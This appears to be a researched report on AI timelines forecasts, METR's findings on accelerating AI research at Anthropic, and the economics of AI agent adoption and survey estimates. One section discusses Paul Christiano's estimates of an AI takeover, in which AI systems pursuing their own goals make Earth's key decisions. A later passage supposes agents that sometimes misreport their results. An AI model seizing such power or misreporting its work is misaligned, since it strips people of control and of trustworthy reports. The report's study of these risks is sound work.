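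The group also extrapolated time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring, but the reassurance is limited because the forecasters chose the inputs to each method and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead attribute the changes mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

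One reason was Kokotajlo's judgment of what an Automated Coder would require. He had thought it would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered that to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. With the four-month doubling time he was using, this change alone would bring the forecast forward by about six months.

The forecasts below for the Automated Coder, as of August, assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

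| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters used the same model, evidence and definition, but the dates by which they put the chance at 90% differ by up to 40 years. Lifland had moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

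Less than three months later, the disagreement had narrowed considerably. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. This was a very large change for Lifland, who in August had thought the easier milestone, the Automated Coder, was equally likely to arrive before or after January 2030.

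### What METR found at Anthropic

The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and had interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate.

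The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the score has been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

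METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI's share matters most for forecasts, because a one-off improvement in training methods would make models more capable without speeding up later progress.

Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

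According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. So the doubling, if it is real, comes from AI working alongside people. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

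### Why a doubling changed so many minds

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If computing power still adds one unit, software must add three, triple its earlier rate, to raise the total from two to four.

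Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, progress rises with the square root of each. Cotra assumes software progress speeds up two to three times, which would take four to nine times the labour with the same computing power. She then raises her estimate to about ten times the labour because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

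Cotra, who took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment, calls her figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the inputs. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, as METR finds when it includes other developers, then by the same arithmetic software progress must be 1.8 times as fast, which takes only about three times the labour. If labour matters twice as much as computing power, tripling software progress takes about five times the labour instead of nine.

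Lifland and his colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They counted 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's benchmark figure, or about 0.7, as AI's contribution. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up was also about five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*.

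They then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028. The earliest median, February 2027, came from running their existing model and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

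These results agree less than the headline suggests, and the methods share much of their evidence. Several depend on data from one company or on METR's interpretation of that data. The February date comes from the rare simulations that happened to match an unexpected outcome, and the model's authors were still trying to explain why it had been wrong. Research taste is also among the hardest skills to measure. The August update cites early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at it, but only on tasks whose answers a program could check.

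The forecast also requires very fast progress from here. OpenAI's agents still fail to finish most two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, and the best models are only borderline at inventing useful tests. Under the forecast, AI would be able to replace the best human researchers entirely by the end of 2027. Steady progress at today's doubled rate might not produce such a jump, but feedback strong enough to double progress every few months could.

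### Christiano's warning

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano, who invented the method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals would make the important decisions on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

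In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, on the current trajectory, a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for an actual takeover. The first estimate can be much higher because an AI could be able to overthrow a government and never do so. If both estimates refer to the same year and assume the same pace of development, they imply about a 30% chance that such an AI, once it exists, would take over.

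Christiano's one-in-three estimate is more relevant to when AI could match human workers. An AI that could defeat a government could presumably also do most office work, so his estimate can be compared with Lifland and colleagues' 35% to 65% for 2027, and it is close to the low end of that range. He does not think such a system would first have to spread through the economy, because developers could train it entirely inside a data centre. If he is right, the slow adoption of earlier technologies is a poor guide to this danger.

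His estimate rests on his own judgment, so readers can't check it as they can the uplift calculation. He knows the training methods unusually well and was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI. His views overlap heavily with those of the AI Futures Project and Cotra, but they all belong to the same small community and have read the same evidence, so their agreement counts for less than it would among independent forecasters.

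### The case for later dates

Some careful forecasts put the automation of AI research well after 2027. METR's Kwa (2026) reduced the AI Futures Project's model to eight parameters in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He published it in February, before this year's evidence of acceleration. His milestone is also narrower than human-level AI, because automating 99% of AI research would not by itself automate the work of lawyers or architects.

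In 2025 Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away. One of his main arguments was that research needs computing power as well as ideas, so a million automated researchers would soon run short of chips. Cotra's calculation accounts for this by giving experiments the same weight as labour. If experiments matter more, the feedback weakens quickly. With labour at one-third of the weight, tripling software progress takes 27 times the labour.

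The data from released models can also be read as a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes this but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. But those models all come from one developer, and most researchers have not had access to them, so adding a few more of them to a chart provides little evidence that growth will keep getting faster.

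Some of the recent growth may also be temporary. Developers have greatly increased the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning. Multiplying that spending tenfold adds little to a training budget when it starts at 1% of the total, but a lot when it starts at half. The doubling time might then return to seven months without any failure of the technology, and the slow column of the table would apply.

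Two more objections come from the AI Futures Project itself. Lifland thought in August that data could limit progress where developers can't rely on AI-generated training data. This matters more for Top-Expert-Dominating AI than for an AI coder, because a program can't grade a negotiation or a treatment plan the way it grades code. Brendan Halstead suggested that trustworthiness might become the limit. If an AI could do the work but sometimes misreported its results, a company would have to keep employing people to check it.

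None of these objections rules out an early date, but together they are a good reason to keep substantial probability on the 2030s and beyond. Sceptics have also been surprised. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate.

### How good have the forecasts been?

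Simple extrapolation has recently underestimated progress. In March 2025 the best model had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes. If that had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about six hours by November 2026, but METR's figure was about 40 hours. METR has changed its tasks since March 2025, but that is unlikely to account for a nearly sevenfold difference.

Cotra has erred in both directions. On 14 January she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In March, after Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, she judged this forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. The November figure of about 40 hours is at her original 80th percentile and less than half of her revised guess. Her original forecast is therefore closer so far, though newer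 models could change this before the year ends.

Her 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy went wrong because of a single input. She made the forecast by comparing the computing power needed for training with estimates based on the brain. According to a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on spending and the price of computation but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, improving by 30% a year makes software about four times as efficient, while improving by 200% a year makes it about 240 times as efficient.

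*AI 2027* erred the other way, predicting faster progress than has occurred. Its title caused some confusion because 2027 was its authors' most likely year, but their median dates were later. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. They were grading their own scenario, and the average obscures the fact that the speed-up of AI research, which drives the scenario, was much further behind than the other measures until METR's report suddenly put it ahead.

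Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* praised the company for making a prediction at all but argued that it was unlikely to come true. METR's findings make a date later in 2027 more plausible than it seemed then, but they don't show that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027.

*AI 2027* was most wrong about how people would react to AI. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but it had not done so by August 2026. The AI Futures Project says its biggest error was about public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey it had chosen as a measure.

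## What sets the speed at which AI agents spread through an economy?

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts adopt them. On a chart, the share of firms using the technology traces an S. Economists often describe this with a logistic curve:

A = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

*A* is the share of eventual users who have adopted by year *t*, *m* is the year when half of them have adopted, and *k* sets the speed. Adoption grows at a rate of *k* × *A* × (1 − *A*), so it is slow at the start, when there are few users to learn from, and near the end, when few firms are left to persuade.

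Going from 10% to 90% adoption raises the ratio of users to non-users 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. The ratio grows by a factor of e^k each year, so this takes ln(81)/k years. That is 11 years if *k* is 0.4 and 4.4 years if *k* is 1.

The curve is much easier to fit afterwards than to use for forecasting. Adoption of 2%, 4% and 7.5% in successive years fits a final share of 20% about as well as one of 100%. The curve also depends on what counts as adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function around the start of 2026, but that most of those used it in three or fewer. A curve for integration would lag well behind one for first use.

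### Why factories waited 40 years for electricity to pay

The economic historian Paul David gave the classic account of slow integration in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The share passed one-half around 1920, and electricity had little effect on productivity growth in manufacturing until then. Those two shares imply a *k* of about 0.15, at which the share would take about 30 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

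In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners often stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on one floor of a lighter building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But an owner with a working factory had little reason to tear it down, and architects had to learn how to design the new kind of factory.

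A company that gives its billing clerks an AI agent but keeps every form and approval is much like a factory that switched from steam to electric power but kept its old line shafts.

Redesigning work can make productivity look worse for a while. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Suppose a billing department spends a tenth of its time for a year cleaning up customer records and rewriting procedures for an agent. Its measured output falls by about 10%, because official statistics don't count clean records as output. Later, when the clean records and new procedures help the department produce more, productivity seems to jump without any investment to explain it. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software would put US productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official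 figure.

The gains from AI may also take time to show up in revenue. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The executives reported larger productivity gains from AI than their own figures for revenue and staff implied. The researchers favor delayed revenue as the explanation, though executives who have just paid for a technology may also overstate its results.

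Adoption has sped up since electricity. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and adopted recent inventions much sooner. This is good evidence against assuming that AI will take as long as the electric motor did. But their lag mostly measures how late a technology arrives in a country, and AI agents have already arrived almost everywhere with an internet connection. There is weaker evidence that firms have become faster at making thorough use of a technology after it arrives.

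### When delegating a task pays

Suppose a person does a task for $400, and an agent charges $20 and succeeds half the time. Somebody checks the result, and if it is wrong, a person does the task from scratch. Delegating costs $20, plus the cost of checking, plus an average of $200 for the redone work. That beats $400 only if checking costs less than $180. In general, an agent pays when

agent's cost + cost of checking < success rate × human cost

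The rule assumes that the checker catches every failure. Suppose instead that checking costs $60 and misses one failure in ten. With a 50% success rate, 5% of delegated tasks fail without being caught, and each of these failures causes a loss. The table gives the average cost of delegating the $400 task, including these losses.

| Loss from an undetected error | Agent succeeds 50% of the time | Agent succeeds 90% of the time |
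|---|---|---|
| None | $260 | $116 |
| $1,000 | $310 | $126 |
| $10,000 | $760 | $216 |
| $50,000 | $2,760 | $616 |

At a 50% success rate, delegating to an agent stops saving money once an undetected error costs more than $2,800. At 90%, the limit is $28,400. If 1% of human work is also wrong and nobody notices, the $2,800 limit rises to about $3,100. An agent can therefore be worth using to draft a sales email but not to set a drug dose, even if it is equally good at both.

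The agent's price hardly matters in this example. Cutting it from $20 to $2 increases the amount the firm can afford to spend on checking from $180 to $198, while raising the success rate to 90% instead increases that amount to $340.

In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes, worth about $86, to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced a draft in about four and a half minutes, and graders preferred its drafts to the expert's work 39% of the time. If the expert reviews one draft and redoes the task whenever the draft loses, the work goes only 1.12 times as fast. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), even a perfect model that answers instantly can make the work at most 404/109, or 3.7, times as fast as long as an expert reviews everything.

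The figure of 1.12 is probably too low, because a losing draft may need only a small correction. But the ceiling of 3.7 doesn't depend on the model. Firms can exceed it only by reviewing faster, for example with automated tests, or by reviewing less.

Firms may well review agents' work less as checking it becomes more expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of verifying the result rises, because experts are scarce and some mistakes take a long time to show up. In its model, competition pushes firms to deploy agents without proper checks, and hidden risks build up. If so, the high cost of checking does more to make the spread of agents dangerous than to slow it.

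The person who decides how carefully to check an agent's work is often an employee who would not bear the full loss from a mistake. In a model of this choice by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (*Delegation and Verification under AI*, 2026), a rational worker may delegate more and check less than the employer would want. The model also implies that a task is worth delegating either every time or never, so a slight improvement in the agent, or in the worker's skill at spotting errors, can abruptly move the worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything.

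Tasks differ in how much an error costs and how hard it is to check the work, so firms will adopt agents at different times for different tasks. These differences alone can produce an S-curve in adoption, even if no firm copies another.

The rule also omits the upfront cost of integration. In the first row of the table, the firm saves $140 a task at a 50% success rate. If integration costs $200,000, the firm has to delegate about 1,430 tasks to recover it. That takes under four months for a company with 5,000 such tasks a year, but 14 years for one with 100. This is one reason large firms tend to adopt agents first. The median firm that Baslandze and colleagues surveyed had 118 employees and expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, enough for many software subscriptions but little redesign.

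### What firms know and who is liable

Much of what a company's employees know is not recorded anywhere. An experienced billing clerk may know that one customer always pays late but must never get a reminder, because of a promise the sales director made. Economists call this tacit knowledge, and an agent can't use it until somebody notices that it matters and writes it down. The rest of the company's information may be scattered across old emails, spreadsheets and systems that don't connect. Agents are good at searching such material, but they need permission to read it, and the people who grant access are usually judged on preventing leaks.

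Employees also have to learn what to delegate. When Baslandze and colleagues asked firms at the end of 2025 about reasons for not investing in AI, 36% cited an untrained workforce and 42% said the technology was too immature. Rapid progress can give firms a reason to wait as well as to adopt, because a firm that waits for an agent that needs less preparation may avoid paying to redesign its work twice.

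Liability increases the loss from an undetected error. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a few hundred dollars to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A firm whose agent approves an unsafe building design faces a far larger loss. Until courts have decided some such cases, neither the firm nor its insurer knows how much to set aside.

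Regulation can also require a person to carry out particular steps. A licensed professional has to sign many audits, prescriptions and structural drawings, however good an AI's draft is. Such rules may outlast the reason for them. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which meet resistance despite being safer than human drivers.

### The steps that stay slow

If agents speed up only part of a process, the rest soon determines how long it takes. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, six of them in clinical trials. Agents that reduce all the other work to nothing would shorten the process to six years, which is only 1.7 times as fast. Speeding up the laboratory further would achieve nothing. (Economists build whole models of growth around such bottlenecks.)

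Kapoor and colleagues also use clinical trials as an example, but they object to merely identifying the bottleneck. They ask what prevents researchers from replacing some trials with computer simulations and how regulators could change their procedures. On this view, how long a bottleneck lasts depends partly on whether people work to remove it.

Physical work is harder to speed up, because robots have to be built, delivered and maintained. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW plant. But they ran for only about 1,250 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year, and they did one narrow task in a place designed for machines. By contrast, an electrician rewiring old houses faces a different layout each time, and a mistake can start a fire.

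Manufacturing robots takes time even after the design works well. A company that builds 10,000 robots in its first year and doubles production every year needs about ten years to make ten million. A software company can serve ten million more customers as soon as it has enough chips to serve them.

Before robots can do physical work, AI can affect it by telling people what to do. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that models have become much better at spotting mistakes in the assembly of IKEA furniture. An agent that can see a wiring job through a phone camera could let a less experienced electrician do more of the job, but the number of electricians would still limit how much work gets done.

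### Chips and money

Agents need computing capacity every minute they run. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Capacity for running agents has grown faster because newer chips have improved more at running models than in raw speed. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity rose 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold.

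*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates how many agents the AI chips from 2025 to 2027 could run, based on expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. With today's most capable models, the chips could run tens of millions to well over a hundred million agents at the same time. Running day and night, those agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents.

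These are upper limits, since developers also use chips for training and research, and data centres may not be ready when the chips are. If only a fifth of the chips ran agents for customers, the range would fall to the equivalent of 28 million to 140 million full-time employees. An hour of an agent's time may also produce far more than an hour of a person's, or nothing usable. Still, computing capacity looks unlikely to prevent very wide use of agents by the end of 2027.

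A shortage of computing power could still slow the spread of agents. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. In an extreme example, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Twelve such doublings would be a 4,096-fold increase in a year, which no chip industry could supply to everyone. If demand across the economy grew even a fraction as fast, prices would rise or developers would ration access, and the least valuable uses would have to wait.

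Someone also has to pay for the chips that agents run on. Li and Bye calculate that if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But if a fifth of the computing capacity served paying customers at current prices, that fifth would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. So either demand will grow considerably faster, prices will fall, or many chips will sit idle.

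Investors who lost money on idle chips would stop paying for new ones, and growth in capacity would slow. But the chips already installed would keep running, and their owners would have to rent them out for whatever they could get. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, internet companies benefited for years from cheap fibre-optic cable that bankrupt firms had laid. A financial crash could therefore make agents cheaper for ordinary firms while delaying better models.

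### Why agents might spread faster than earlier technologies

Agents reach customers over networks that already exist, whereas electricity needed power stations and wires before a factory could use it. Once a firm has connected an agent to its systems and decided what it may do, the developer can replace the model with a better one overnight. The first integration may take years, but each later improvement requires little extra work from the firm. This may help explain OpenAI's monthly doubling. Its researchers already had the software, permissions and tests in place, so they could delegate more as soon as the models improved. Most employers have none of this in place, and unlike OpenAI, they have to pay the market price for its models.

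The price of AI is falling quickly, at least on one measure. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year over the past five years, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did it for 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost fell 18 times as fast as it did for lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as it did for electricity.

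Prices across the whole market have fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) adjusted list prices for model quality and found that the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall after January 2026. The data did not establish any decline in the price per completed task. The two results are compatible because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu tracks all models on sale. Zhu's per-task data also include too few of the cheapest models to test the 13-fold estimate.

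Firms can therefore get last year's ability for very little, but the best agent still costs about as much as before. Cheap models matter most for work that software can check, such as sorting millions of documents or testing code. Where a person has to read every result, that person's wages make up most of the cost, so making the agent free would change little.

Agents could also do much of the integration themselves. Suppose a firm takes 24 months to integrate an agent, with 15 spent on software and data and nine on contracts, approvals and training. If agents did the software and data work five times as fast, the total would fall to 12 months. If they did it instantly, the total would fall to nine months, and integration more than twice as fast would be a large change for an economy.

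New firms can avoid most of this, because they have no old systems to convert and no staff to retrain. If firms built around agents start with 1% of a market, at first double their share every year, and follow a logistic curve, they will have half the market after 6.6 years. Established firms would have to respond before then or shrink. Such rapid growth seems plausible in bookkeeping or software development, where a customer can switch suppliers within weeks. It is much less plausible for hospitals and electricity grids, where a newcomer needs licences, buildings and trust that takes years to earn.

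### Is AI still a "normal technology"?

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, has become the main statement of the case for slow diffusion. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will absorb AI as they absorbed electricity and the internet, and that it won't behave like a separate species with its own plans for the economy. As those examples show, they think a normal technology can still have major effects.

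David's history fits their argument well for established firms, but less well for new firms and for firms that have already integrated an agent and are only waiting for a better model. Agents can also do at least part of the work of redesigning the firms that adopt them, which electric motors couldn't do for factories.

The main disagreement is over how much of a firm's reorganization agents can do themselves. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to verify and open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers outright. Converting a database is easy to verify, but deciding what a billing department should look like once agents do most of the billing is open-ended, and somebody has to decide that before the larger gains appear.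 Agents have improved fast at the freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index*, but clients supplied the briefs for those projects, and a firm redesigning itself has to write its own brief.

The claim that organisations set the pace is therefore well supported for now, but it doesn't imply the same pace everywhere. Suppose that in half of an economy, work is easy to check, mistakes do little harm and no licence is needed, and agents spread with a *k* of 1. In the other half, *k* is 0.2, a little faster than factory electrification. Both halves start at 10% adoption. After 4.4 years, adoption is 90% in the fast half and 21% in the slow half, or about 56% overall. Reaching 90% overall takes 18 years. For the first few years, software firms would give the impression that agents were spreading much faster than hospitals would suggest.

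## How widely do firms and workers use AI agents so far?

About a quarter of US businesses used AI in some form by October 2026. The number that hand long tasks to agents is much less certain, because the official survey measures only AI use in general. A florist who had a chatbot write an advertisement and a bank that runs thousands of agents both count as users.

Suppose the billing company from earlier has 100 employees. One of them asked a chatbot about a spreadsheet last week, so the company counts as using AI. If 15 employees use it every day, frequent use is 15%. If three engineers give agents jobs as long as the database migration, delegation is 3%. Integration may still be zero if every invoice goes through the same forms and approvals as before. People often quote one of these four measures as if it were another.

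### Why estimates range from 10% to 78%

The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The share jumped to about 18% when the bureau began asking about AI in any business function.

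The new wording mattered most where AI had little to do with production. Figures in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) imply that reported use in manufacturing rose from about 5% to 12%. A furniture maker whose marketing staff used a chatbot could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Estimates of AI use also depend on how firms are weighted. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56%. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026 when they counted every firm equally, and 32% when they weighted firms by employment. The second figure means that 32% of employees worked at a firm that used AI, whether or not they used it themselves.

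The table shows how far US estimates from late 2025 differ. The last three come from surveys that Allen compares.

| What the survey counts | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | about 10% |
| Firms using AI in any function | 18% |
| Employees at firms using AI in any function | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Employees at firms using language models, according to executives | 54% |
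| Employees at firms using any AI, according to executives | 78% |

Weighting can't explain the difference between 32% and 78%, because both figures are weighted by employment. Allen suggests that people answering the Census survey may think it covers only substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report AI use. He considers the Census survey the best source for the share of firms that use AI, and the worker survey the best source for the share of people who do.

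Other surveys of executives also give high figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. More than half of the US firms that Baslandze and colleagues surveyed had invested in AI by the end of 2025.

Spending records don't depend on how a survey question is worded, but they have other weaknesses. More than half of the businesses tracked by Ramp, a corporate card company, paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp's customers are not a random sample of US firms, and its data could miss some users because they leave out free tools and AI built into other software. In January, Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) attributed the difference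 between Ramp's figure and the Census Bureau's to the old Census question. The new question closed part of the gap, but Ramp's share is still about twice the Census figure.

### Growth, size, sector and country

Under the new wording, the Census figure rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey period ending on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, published by Fortune in December, also puts the figure at a quarter.

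If all firms eventually adopt AI, this growth gives the logistic curve from the previous section a *k* of about 0.5. The rise from 3.7% to 10% in about two years under the old question also gives about 0.5, so the change of wording nearly doubled the reported share of firms using AI but made little difference to the pace. At that pace, AI use would take nearly nine years to rise from 10% to 90% of firms.

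Comparisons with later surveys may be harder because the question's wording has changed. Since 19 October, because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). A business owner who uses a chatbot for emails might hesitate to call it superintelligence.

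Larger firms use AI more. In Willison's averages of the six surveys up to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and between 21% and 24% in every size group below 50. Applying these rates to the numbers of firms and employees in Allen's note implies that about 23% of firms use AI and that 34% of employees work at firms that do.

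AI use rose later among small firms than among larger ones. From December to May, it rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Fewer than 20% of firms with one to four employees used AI in May, but an average of 23.3% did in the surveys up to October. Firms as a whole seem to have slightly underestimated their future AI use. From December to May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

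AI use varies by sector at least as much as by firm size. In early May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with 19.8% of firms nationally. The highest rates are among very large firms in certain sectors. Bonney and colleagues found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI.

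It is harder to say how health care compares with other sectors. In Census data, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI by early October, slightly more than the national 24.6%, but in Ramp's data the sector ranks below manufacturing and retail. The think tank EIG puts the standard errors of the Census sector figures at one to three percentage points, so health care's lead could be partly noise. A clinic that drafts letters with a chatbot also counts the same as one that has redesigned its patient care around AI.

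AI use also varies widely between countries. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, with shares ranging from about 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms and asks about specific technologies, so its results are hard to compare with American surveys and don't show whether European firms are ahead of American ones. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that AI use was concentrated in a few regions and tasks, as with earlier technologies.

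### How often people use it

In November 2025, 41% of US workers said they used generative AI at work. About 35% had used it in the previous week, but 12% had used it every day, according to the worker survey in Allen's note. The pollster Gallup found that 8% of workers used AI daily in mid-2025. Its *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that the share was 16% in the third quarter of 2026, when 53% used AI at least a few times a year. So daily use doubled in little more than a year, but most people who use AI at work still don't use it daily.

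Despite their enthusiasm for AI, executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week, according to Yotzov and colleagues. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports, based on business customers' records, that six months after their company adopted ChatGPT, early-career employees were sending 13 more messages a week than executives. Surveys, by contrast, often show leaders using AI more than their staff.

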